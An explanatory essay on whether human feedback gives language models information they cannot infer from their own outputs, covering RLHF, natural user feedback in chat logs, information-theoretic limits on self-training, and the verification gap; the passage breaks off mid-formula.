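# Whether human feedback contains information that language models cannot infer from their own outputs

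## How language models are trained on human feedback

Human feedback is any judgement, correction or other reaction that a person gives to a language model's answer. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. It comes from paid annotators, who compare answers for developers, and from ordinary users, who rate a reply or complain about it in their next message. Collecting it is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have language models do the judging instead. Whether this loses anything depends on whether human feedback contains information that a model could not have worked out alone.

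### The training pipeline

The first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, uses no human feedback. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that comes next. The model learns a great deal about language and the world this way, but a likely continuation of a question may not be a helpful answer, since on many web pages one question follows another.

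In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap for GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which earlier researchers had tried on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This gave them a reasonable starting model for the feedback stage that followed.

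For about 33,000 prompts, the researchers had a contractor rank between four and nine answers sampled from their models. Each ranking breaks down into preference comparisons, which record the answer the contractor preferred out of two answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The judgements were fairly noisy, with the contractors who produced the training data agreeing with each other 72.6% of the time.

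The comparisons then served to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. What links scores to human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula turns the difference of 1 into 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so a person should pick A about three times in four. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, it is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, in which case the adjustment moves the two scores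 closer together or reverses their order. A score has meaning only relative to other scores, because adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction.

In the last step, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the quantity to maximise as the average score minus β times the KL divergence between the model and its starting version. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Without this penalty, the model drifts towards unusual answers, where the reward model's scores are unreliable because its training data included no human judgements of such answers.

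Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the full-sized model the same way, its answers won 85% of comparisons with the original's. People write demonstrations and rank answers, but nobody reads the answers that the model produces in the final step of training. In that step, the model learns what people want only through the single number that the reward model gives each answer.

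Researchers use several variations on this pipeline. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), describes AI feedback, in which a language model judges answers in place of a person, often against a list of written principles. A model judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to pick the better of two answers or to assess whether an answer meets a criterion. Model judges can supply comparisons for training, and researchers also rely on them heavily to measure whether the training worked.

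### Annotators and users

Feedback can be a score, a ranking or a written comment. Fernandes and colleagues point out that scores and rankings cannot convey in any detail what was wrong with an answer. Who gives the feedback matters at least as much as its form.

An annotator usually judges an answer to somebody else's prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors could misunderstand what customers intended by their prompts. The researchers told the contractors to infer the intention as best they could and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. This is a sensible rule for keeping data clean, but it also removes some of the cases in which the customer's own reaction would have been most informative.

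Users know what they wanted, but they follow no guidelines, generally see one answer rather than several, and mostly don't share their opinions. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users who give explicit ratings at 1–3%, but this figure comes from a vendor's blog post and deserves some caution. The paper adds that users who do give ratings tend to have strong positive or negative opinions. Researchers have therefore turned to what users already write during conversations, which takes no extra effort.

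### Five kinds of feedback in conversation

Most of this work uses a classification from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), which adapted it from earlier research on dialogue errors. It has four negative categories and one positive. The examples below are invented, for a user who has asked for a three-day plan for Lisbon. The last column shows how many cases of each kind the researchers found when they read a sample of real conversations.

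| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases (of 101) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Plan three days in Lisbon for me, hour by hour." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, that museum is in Porto. Swap it for one in Lisbon." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure? How do I get from one to the next?" | 24 |
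| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

The categories differ greatly in how much information they convey. A correction identifies the error and how to fix it, whereas after "that's wrong" the model has to work out both. Praise is rare, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because correcting a model helps the user get a better answer, while thanking it does not.

The boundaries between categories are also less firm than they look in a table. In one case, a user asked how the model worked, received a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" A machine classifier labeled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labeled it a new question. When a second person re-annotated part of the sample, agreement on whether a conversation contained feedback was 0.65 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

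Another difficulty is that some complaints concern the user more than the answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a person who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, though the original recipe may have been good. They had a language model classify negative feedback by whether it should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the model judged that 47.9% of cases should. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its judgments. On that estimate, roughly half of users' objections reflect their own circumstances or tastes.

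### How common such feedback is

Nearly all the evidence comes from two public logs of conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations that visitors to a free website held with 25 models between April and August 2023. The research group LMSYS ran the site, which let people chat with one model or compare two side by side. Almost half the conversations were with one small open model, Vicuna-13B, and the release includes no preference votes. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,039,785 conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to share their transcripts in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) puts several such datasets, including WildChat, into one format, for a total of over 2.3 million conversations, and adds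 a browser extension that lets people rate and donate their own chats.

The 101 cases in the table came from the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS. The annotator excluded conversations that were offensive or not in English, and 77 of the remaining 223, about a third, contained feedback. A sample of 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot dataset contained only 11 instances of feedback, even though annotators counted 48 chatbot errors in it. The 2024 paper interprets this as a sign that people give more feedback as models improve. That may be right, but the two datasets had different users and purposes, so comparing them provides only weak evidence of a trend.

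In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first for feedback in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and the share was higher later in a conversation. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the counts were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86.

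These proportions are not rates for chatbot use as a whole. The LMSYS conversations were ones that the earlier study had already found to contain feedback. Later turns also come disproportionately from people who are still trying to get what they asked for, because satisfied people leave. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), which pairs transcripts with participants' own accounts of how the task turned out, failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages and successful ones 3.12. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) describes the same pattern among programmers, whose longer chats tend to turn into repeated rounds of generating and revising.

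Figures for whole logs are lower, since about 59% of WildChat conversations end after a single exchange and so cannot contain this kind of feedback. Wang and colleagues report that among 88,920 WildChat conversations labeled with GPT-4, 12% were marked as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched LMSYS automatically and found 173,859 apparent cases. When they tested the method against their manual labels, only 43% of its detections were correct, which would leave about 75,000 genuine cases. That is still more than twice the number of prompts in the InstructGPT comparison data, and the feedback came without paying annotators.

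Some dissatisfaction leaves little or no trace in the text. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) had users report their own dissatisfaction and tested whether software could detect it from their messages. On their measure, random guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect detector would score 100%. The best detectors in English beat guessing by up to 15 percentage points. One *MonitrLLM* participant gave a positive rating to a conversation that looked productive throughout, and only the note on the outcome showed that the task had failed.

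The logs also record models from 2023 and early 2024, and current systems make different mistakes. A larger WildChat release runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes in traffic, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024.

### What depends on the answer

User feedback is plentiful, cheap to collect and messy. It varies in how much it adds to what a model could infer from its own outputs. A model that rereads its own travel plan might well discover that one of the museums is in Porto, but it has no obvious way to discover that the person asking about pasta is vegan. Much real feedback lies between these cases, and researchers disagree about how useful it is. Liu and colleagues concluded that it is a noisy signal to learn from, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2026 that it is a strong one that model judges overlook.

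If language models can supply the judgements used in training themselves, developers gain nothing by paying annotators or storing private conversations, and they can generate as many comparisons as their computers allow. Otherwise, a model that learns only from its own judgements will stop improving once it has learned what they contain, and further progress will require asking people.

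## What it means for a model to be unable to infer something

Whether feedback tells a model anything new depends on what information the model already had. Information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, provides a way to measure how much of the feedback is new. But Shannon's measure ignores how much computation an inference takes, so it has to be modified to fit real models.

### How much feedback adds

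The question involves five variables. T is the target, meaning the answer, or the property of an answer, that would count as right for a given request. M is the model's weights, and X is the prompt, including any earlier messages. G is everything the model writes in response, including drafts, answers and criticisms of its own work. F is the feedback.

The measure starts from uncertainty. If T can take several values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

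H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits, and a certainty has none. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another: I(T;F) = H(T) − H(T | F), where the vertical bar means "given". For feedback to a language model, the relevant reduction is the one that remains after taking account of everything the model already had:

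I(T;F | M,X,G) = H(T | M,X,G) − H(T | M,X,G,F).

The conditional information in human feedback is what the feedback adds about the target once the model's weights, the prompt and the outputs are known. It is zero if the target already follows from those three. A correction can therefore be true and useful to another model but add no information for this one.

The probabilities in these formulas describe a population of similar conversations, not the confidence the model expresses. H(T | M,X) is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal reasoner who could work out everything the weights and the prompt imply. Bits measure amount, not importance, so a choice between two fonts and a choice between two drug doses can each carry 1 bit of information.

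### Why a model's own outputs add nothing

A language model M computes probabilities from its weights and the prompt X, then uses random numbers to pick each word. These random numbers are independent of what the user wants, the target T. Someone who knew M and X completely would therefore learn nothing more about T by reading the output G, or I(T;G | M,X) = 0. This holds for a single answer, a hundred drafts or a long self-critique, as long as the model has no tools such as web search, which would bring in text from outside.

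The general principle is the data-processing inequality. If A affects C only through B, then I(A;C) can be no larger than I(A;B). If a witness to a fair coin toss reports the result correctly 90% of the time, the report carries 0.53 bits of information about the result. A second person who hears only the report and repeats it with 90% accuracy passes on 0.32 bits. Someone who repeated it without error would preserve all 0.53 bits but could not add to them without seeing the coin.

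Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that B and C together carry about A splits in two ways:

I(A;B) + I(A;C | B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B | C).

Since C depends on A only through B, I(A;C | B) is zero. This leaves I(A;C) = I(A;B) − I(A;B | C). Because I(A;B | C) is never negative, I(A;C) is at most I(A;B).

The outputs still matter, because feedback often makes no sense without them. Suppose a user wants one of two equally likely options, the model picks one at random, and the user replies "wrong". The reply alone doesn't reveal which option the user wanted, but someone who also sees the model's choice can work it out, gaining 1 bit of information. That bit comes entirely from the feedback, because the model chose at random. A developer who kept users' complaints but discarded the answers would lose much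 of the information in the complaints.

### A recipe and a line of code

Suppose that 20% of the people who ask for a pasta recipe are vegan, and that nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. The entropy of the target is

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits.

If every vegan replies "make it vegan" and nobody else does, the next message reveals whether the user is vegan, which provides 0.72 bits of information on average. The request provides 2.32 bits when it comes, and its absence provides 0.32. The model could not infer this information through any amount of reasoning, because vegans and non-vegans sent the same prompt to the same weights. It could reasonably add a vegan variation below the recipe, which would spare some users a second message, but it would still not know which kind of user it was answering.

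The figure depends on how users behave. If half the vegans give up without complaining, silence becomes ambiguous and the average falls to 0.27 bits. The figure also depends on the prompt. If an earlier message about tofu had made it 95% likely that the user was vegan, the feedback could add at most 0.29 bits.

The second example comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who took an instruction to proceed with an installation "only if is_admin == True" and changed True to False. The variable records whether the person installing the software has administrator rights, which installation commonly requires. If a user replies "it should be True, not False", the model could probably have inferred that correction from its weights and the surrounding code. However, some installers deliberately refuse to run with administrator rights. If users wanted the opposite condition in 2% of such requests, the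 correction would provide at most 0.14 bits of information.

The correction can still help, because the model may not have checked its answer. The researchers planted reversals of this type in answers to 500 difficult prompts and asked two models to improve the answers without any hint from a user. According to a model judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash repaired 88.5% of the faults and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repaired 49.4%. For most of these faults, Gemini only had to be asked to improve the answer. The failures are harder to interpret, because the information needed for the fix might have been absent from the model's weights and prompt, or present but hard for the model to find.

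### When an inference costs too much

Shannon's measure treats a fact as known if unlimited computation could extract it. Every model works within limits, so a version for limited reasoners is needed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built one by specifying a family V of predictors that a reasoner can use. For each predictor, they average the surprise, −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the true value. The lowest average that any member of V achieves is H_V. The usable information that F carries about T is then

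I_V(F → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | F).

If V contains every possible predictor, this reduces to Shannon's definition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form, which counts only the information a reasoner can use beyond what another variable provides. Applied to feedback, this is H_V(T | M,X,G) − H_V(T | M,X,G,F). The difference is positive whenever the feedback helps a reasoner limited to the predictors in V, even if the answer was already implicit in the weights.

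Encryption shows how much Shannon information and usable information can differ. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation can decrypt a message, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans. To anyone with ordinary resources, the encrypted version is close to useless. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, and that the data-processing inequality does not hold for it. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the compatible point that processing creates no new Shannon information but puts existing information into a form that a limited predictor can use.

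Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, offer a simpler case. A record has n positions, with a mark in one of them. A reader who can inspect only b positions obtains, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits.

With eight positions, the complete record contains 3 bits of information about where the mark is. A reader who inspects four positions finds the mark half the time and otherwise has four candidates left, so the average gain is 2 bits. The reader can get more information by searching further, even though the record stays the same. Similarly, a model can access more of what its weights imply by sampling more answers or reasoning for longer.

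A related measure separates what a limited observer can learn from what looks random to it. From all the programs that can predict some data within a fixed running time, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the average surprise remaining when it predicts the data. The length of that program is the epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy.

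They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. They trained language models on three rules to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly mastered rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly but steadily on rule 54. In all three cases, the rule and the starting row completely determine the result, so a reasoner with unlimited computation would have no uncertainty. The models failed on rule 30 because they had no feasible way to compute the answer, not because they lacked information.

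This is a reason not to read too much into a model's failures. Epiplexity is less suitable for measuring individual pieces of feedback, because Finzi and colleagues designed it to measure structure regardless of its relevance to any particular task. Usable information is a closer fit because it always concerns a specified target.

### Four reasons for missing something

A model that fails to produce what a user wanted may be in any of four situations, which call for different remedies:

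- **The information is absent.** The user's company renamed a function yesterday, and neither the weights nor the prompt contain the new name. More thinking cannot help.
- **The information is present but too costly to compute.** The answer follows from what the model has, but finding it would take more computation than anyone has allotted.
- **The information is easy to reach, but the model doesn't look for it.** A brief check would reveal the reversed condition, and the model answers without making one.
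- **The model knows the possible standards but not which one applies.** It can write a vegan recipe or a meat one, and a formal letter or a friendly one, but the prompt doesn't settle the choice.

In Shannon's terms, an unknown standard is a kind of absent information. I list it separately because very little may be missing. Specifying one of eight equally likely house styles takes only 3 bits, which a user can supply in a word, whereas explaining an unfamiliar style could take pages. A model that has learned the options can also prompt the user to choose one, or provide more than one version.

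The same kind of feedback can fall under different headings depending on the conversation, as the invented examples below illustrate.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Why the model may have missed it | When it could have inferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | "I meant python the snake." | The prompt fits two requests | Earlier messages concern reptiles |
| Taste | "Too cheerful." | It knows many tones but not this user's preference | It has notes from past conversations |
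| Outcome in the world | "The code crashed." | The cause lies in the user's computer, or tracing the program takes too long | The program is short and self-contained |
| Factual correction | "That museum is in Porto." | It never checked, or the fact is newer than its training data | The weights contain the fact |
| Choice of standard | "Mark it as a first-year essay." | It knows several marking schemes | The prompt names the course |

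Some crash reports contain only information that a model could in principle infer from the code it wrote. Whether a self-contained program crashes on a given input follows from the code and the rules of the programming language. A model that knows both has enough information to work out the answer, although it may be unable to trace a million steps. But if an old library on the user's machine caused the crash, the model could not discover that by tracing the code.

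Rephrased requests also vary in how much conditional information they add. A user who repeats an instruction the model overlooked adds little, while one who rewords an ambiguous request may add a lot. We therefore cannot measure how much of the feedback was new by counting messages of each kind.

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can help it find a repair. In a smaller run of the experiment with planted faults, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the simulated user say only that the answer was wrong. Across four kinds of fault, this raised the share of successful repairs by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen. The complaint conveyed that a fault existed, but not where it was or how to fix it, so the models must have found the repairs using what they already had.

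### The argument that self-training adds no information

The data-processing inequality also underlies a more ambitious claim, about training rather than single conversations. Here T covers what people want from answers in general, and the claim is that a model cannot learn more about it by training on its own outputs. The argument has four premises:

1. Everything the model has learned about T is in its current weights, M₁.
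2. The model generates training data using only those weights and random numbers unrelated to T.
3. Training produces new weights, M₂, from the old weights, the generated data and more unrelated random numbers.
4. Processing cannot increase information about T.

Therefore, I(T;M₂) ≤ I(T;M₁), and the same reasoning applies to every later round. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this limit Generative Containment in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. If the premises are true, it holds however the developer generates the data and trains on them. Li and colleagues derive the same limit for a new model that learns only from the generated data.

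The conclusion rules out gains, but it doesn't imply that the model gets worse. Zenil and colleagues point out that a model which imitated its own outputs perfectly would reproduce itself. Losses arise because real training uses limited samples. Suppose each generation copies the output frequencies in N samples from the previous one. Diversity, meaning the chance that two random outputs differ, then falls on average by a fraction 1/N of its current value per generation, or 1% with 100 samples. This calculation leaves out nearly everything specific to neural networks, so it helps explain why they lose diversity but can't be used to predict how fast.

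Li and colleagues describe a different kind of decline, which they saw in unfinished work, but they give no figures. They repeatedly trained a model judge on its previous verdicts while keeping the answers it assessed the same. The judge accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them. A judge that rejects everything provides no information about the answers, because its verdict doesn't depend on them.

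### Objections to the argument

Some models improve without labels from people, which seems to conflict with this argument. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) concludes that self-improvement is computational rather than statistical, because training makes knowledge the model already had easier to access. A model might need fifty attempts to find a good answer before training and only one afterwards. It would be much more useful, even though it had gained no information by Shannon's measure. The argument is therefore valid, but it limits the information a model can gain, not how much its performance can improve.

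The standard example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues note that it used no human games and that a short program can specify both the rules and the learning method, yet the trained network contains megabytes of learned strategy. Good chess strategy follows from the rules, and computation made it usable. How far this applies to feedback depends on what the model has to infer. Whether a person asking for pasta is vegan, for example, doesn't follow from a set of rules the way the winner of a chess game does.

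Another objection is that few practical systems are closed in the way the premises require. If some outside signal S affects training, Li and colleagues show that the limit becomes

I(T;M₂) ≤ I(T;M₁) + I(T;S | M₁).

The added term has the same form as the conditional information in feedback. S could be human feedback, but it could also be test results, experimental measurements or compiler output. Zenil and colleagues therefore distinguish between being independent of human labour and being isolated. A system that reads instruments and runs experiments may need very little help from people and still receive plenty of information from outside. The formula sets an upper limit on the information a model can gain from S, and a badly designed training method could fail to use any of it.

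Li and colleagues also count proof checkers and fixed model judges as outside signals, but these do not always add information. A proof checker's verdict follows from the proof and the rules of logic. If the model's weights already contain those rules, the verdict adds no Shannon information, however much usable information it provides. Tests that a programmer wrote for a particular project can add information because they also record what the programmer wanted. A frozen copy of the original model, used as a judge, can help later versions retain the original's information, but by the data-processing inequality it cannot give them information the original lacked. A judge with different training, or one that applies principles written by people, can add new information.

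Prompts are an easily overlooked source of outside information. Real users' questions show what people need help with, even if nobody comments on the answers. If a developer trains a model on its own replies to new questions from users, any improvement might therefore come partly from the questions.

Another objection is that a model may have learned a great deal about what people tend to approve of before any annotator sees its answers. Pretraining text includes book reviews, corrections on forums, comments on code and arguments about good writing, all of which record human judgements. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) similarly reports that a few examples were enough to bring out strong reasoning abilities that pretraining had already produced. This doesn't refute the argument, since M₁ includes whatever pretraining taught. It does mean that feedback expressing common opinions may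 add little, though a particular user's circumstances remain unknown.

### Approval as evidence and approval as the goal

So far we have treated T as a fixed target that feedback helps to locate. This is reasonable for factual questions. The museum is in Porto whether or not anyone objects, and the user's correction is evidence of its location. A map would be equally good evidence, and a mistaken correction would be worse than none.

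For other requests, the person's reaction is part of what makes the answer good. If someone wants a birthday poem that they will find funny, their laughter is part of what they asked for, not an imperfect measurement of some separate quality. If T is the user's reaction itself, honest feedback removes all remaining uncertainty about T, and a model can replace that feedback only by predicting the reaction. Most requests depend on both the user's reaction and facts independent of it. A travel plan, for example, has to get the opening hours right and also suit the traveller's idea of a pleasant day.

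Disagreement means something different under each of these views. The contractors who compared answers for OpenAI agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose one answer in each pair was truly better, either was equally likely to be the better one, and contractors made independent errors at the same rate. Each contractor would then have been right about 84% of the time, and each judgement would carry about 0.36 bits about which answer was better. Combining several judgements of the same pair would average out the errors. If the contractors instead had different but legitimate preferences, averaging would discard information about what each of them wanted.

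Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only complaints from real conversations that passed their filter for feedback relevant to everyone. The filter made sense for finding general improvements, but it removed cases like the vegan recipe, where the model most clearly could not have inferred what the user wanted. Their experiments therefore concentrate on feedback that a sufficiently capable model might be able to infer.

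Approval can also be a poor guide to a person's own interests, since someone may like an answer and later regret following it. Defining T as the immediate reaction would rule out such mistakes by definition. For advice about health or money, at least, T should include what happens afterwards, so the immediate reaction is only evidence about T.

### Which model, what context and how much computation

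Whether something can be inferred depends on the model. Gemini repaired far more of the reversed conditions than Qwen did, given the same prompts and faulty answers. Stronger models don't always benefit less from feedback, because a very weak model might be unable to act on a hint such as "check your if statement". The hint helps most when a model can use it but would not have found the fault alone.

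Whether feedback adds information depends just as much on the context, X. If an assistant keeps notes and the user mentioned being vegan last week, that fact is now part of X, and hearing it again adds nothing. Training M can also make feedback less informative. Once a model has learned from many users that a certain explanation is confusing, the next complaint about it contains less new information, so a later chatbot may fully predict feedback that an early one could not have anticipated.

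Finally, any claim about what a model cannot infer needs to specify how much computation the model can use. The recoverable signal is the part of the feedback's content that a given model could infer from its weights, the prompt and its own outputs with that amount of computation. A model may recover little in one quick answer, more when a developer asks it to review its work, and still more from a thousand attempts. Giving the model access to a tool also changes its context, because the tool's output can contain facts that the model could not have produced with any amount of computation.

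These conditions limit what a failure to correct an answer can show. Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that the feedback contains a signal "not encoded in the model's weights", partly because model judges often overlook corrections that came from feedback. In their comparison, the model without feedback had one attempt at a revision and a general instruction to look for gaps and inaccuracies. Gemini failed to repair 11.5% of the reversed conditions, but it might have repaired some of them without user feedback if it had been given repeated attempts or a chance to run the code.

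## What a model can recover by judging itself

If a model can pick out the good answers from several of its own attempts, a developer can train it on those answers, and an annotator who would have chosen the same ones adds nothing. This is the best reason to think that much human feedback is redundant, and for some tasks the evidence is strong.

### The verification gap

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, for instance, while solving it can take half an hour. The verification gap is the amount by which a model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it by having models judge their own answers and discard those they rated poorly:

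gap = average quality of the answers kept − average quality of all the answers.

Suppose a model samples 100 answers to a maths problem and 40 of them are correct. It then judges its answers, approving 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are correct, a gap of 24 percentage points over the original 40%. If the developer then trains the model to imitate the kept answers, its accuracy on such problems should rise to about 64%, even though nobody has marked any answers. The gap would be zero if the model approved correct and wrong answers equally often. The answers also have to differ, because selecting among identical answers cannot improve accuracy.

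A model can judge its answers without reading them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a majority vote, in which the model answers a question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. On three of the paper's test sets, the vote was right more often than a single answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered over many different answers, the vote selects the correct answer. But if it makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, the vote selects that mistake, and training on the result makes the mistake more common.

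Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained models that had received no feedback training, sampling 128 answers to each question. The smallest models had almost no gap on maths problems, even though they solved some of them. With some judging prompts, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. Larger models can therefore replace more of the feedback a person might give on this kind of task.

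Trivia questions gave a very different result. Qwen-2 72B, the largest model in its family, answered 41% correctly, and discarding the answers it rated poorly changed this by less than one percentage point. A model that can't name a novel's author is usually no better at recognising the name. Self-review may therefore miss the misplaced museum in the Lisbon travel plan. The error may be a slip in a long answer, and the model may give the right location when asked directly. But if it gets the location wrong then too, rereading the plan won't help.

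A model may gain little from judging its own answers even when they are easy to check in theory, as in sudoku. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and selecting among its own answers raised this to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that these models' pretraining data included plenty of checked maths but little checked sudoku. This explanation is plausible, though they proposed it after seeing the results.

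### Sharpening

A model can recognise answers it rarely produces because scoring an answer and finding one are different computations. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* points out that the probability a model assigns to a given answer is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Finding the most probable answer can be infeasible, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. The paper uses the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards answers it already rates highly.

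In the simplest version, an answer's rating is the logarithm of its probability, p. The developer trains the model to raise this rating, with a penalty β for moving away from the original model, as in RLHF. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

p × exp(log p / β) = p^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, this squares the original probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. For three answers, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. As β approaches zero, the model comes closer to always giving the most probable answer.

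The researchers tried this on seven models and six tasks by sampling 50 answers and choosing the most probable. This often beat the usual method of taking the most probable word at each step, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers gave an improvement without so much sampling. They also proved that this kind of fine-tuning needs good coverage, meaning the original model must already give good answers a reasonable probability. Reinforcement learning can partly overcome this limit by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

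Sharpening can improve average performance while making a model worse for a minority. In the pasta example, 20% of the people asking are vegan, and the prompt doesn't reveal which. A model that wrote a vegan recipe 20% of the time, regardless of the user, would choose the right kind for 68% of them. After squaring, it would write a vegan recipe about 6% of the time and choose the right kind for 76%. The model has improved by the usual measures, but a vegan's chance of getting a suitable recipe has fallen by more than two thirds.

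### Where the gains stop

Repeating the process soon stops helping. Song and colleagues put models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters through several rounds of judging and training on school maths problems, and the verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models did not keep improving for longer. Some of the early progress in the two smaller models came from learning to put answers in the required format rather than from better reasoning.

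The earlier example shows why the gap disappears. After one round, 64% of the model's answers are correct, and the other 36% resemble wrong answers that the judge has already approved. If the judge is consistent, it will approve them again, so it has nothing left to filter out. The models' answers also became less varied. Over successive rounds, the models became more likely to give a correct answer within a few samples, but less likely to give one within a large number. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, and so trained themselves out of giving them.

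When the gap is zero, one way of judging no longer helps, but the model may still gain from another. Song and colleagues combined three judging methods by keeping only the answers that passed all of them. For Qwen-2 72B, this raised the gap to 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single method. Using a stronger model as the judge also widened the gap. For any one judge, however, the gap narrowed as the model producing the answers got better, because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

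Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with a pair of equations. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about the answers it produces, and U_v is its uncertainty about those it selects. Lower values are supposed to indicate greater ability. The difference, G = U_s − U_v, drives both of them down:

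dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE.

Here t is training time, E is a quantity that grows with the gap, and α is larger than β because producing improves faster than selecting. If E is simply proportional to G, the gap closes exponentially, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and the model's final uncertainty is

U_s(final) = U_s(start) − G(start) × α/(α − β).

Suppose U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.6. If training doesn't improve the model's ability to select (β = 0), U_s falls to 0.6 and stays there. If selecting improves half as fast as producing, both end up at 0.2. A model can therefore improve well beyond its original standard of judgement, but only if training also improves its judgement.

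The predicted curves fit the training runs well, but Sun and colleagues chose the equations to describe the pattern and did not derive them from how neural networks learn. Their measure of ability is also weak, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. In further experiments, they added a limited number of judgements from a different model, which improved the final result by about the same amount whether they were added early or late. They didn't test human judgements, but if those work the same way, a developer could train a model on its own judgements until it stops improving and then pay annotators.

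### Labels that predict one another

Judging each answer separately ignores what the judgements have in common. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label a whole set of examples and looked for labels that made sense together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as that one reply is more helpful and harmless than another. It then searches for the true-or-false labels that maximise

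U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

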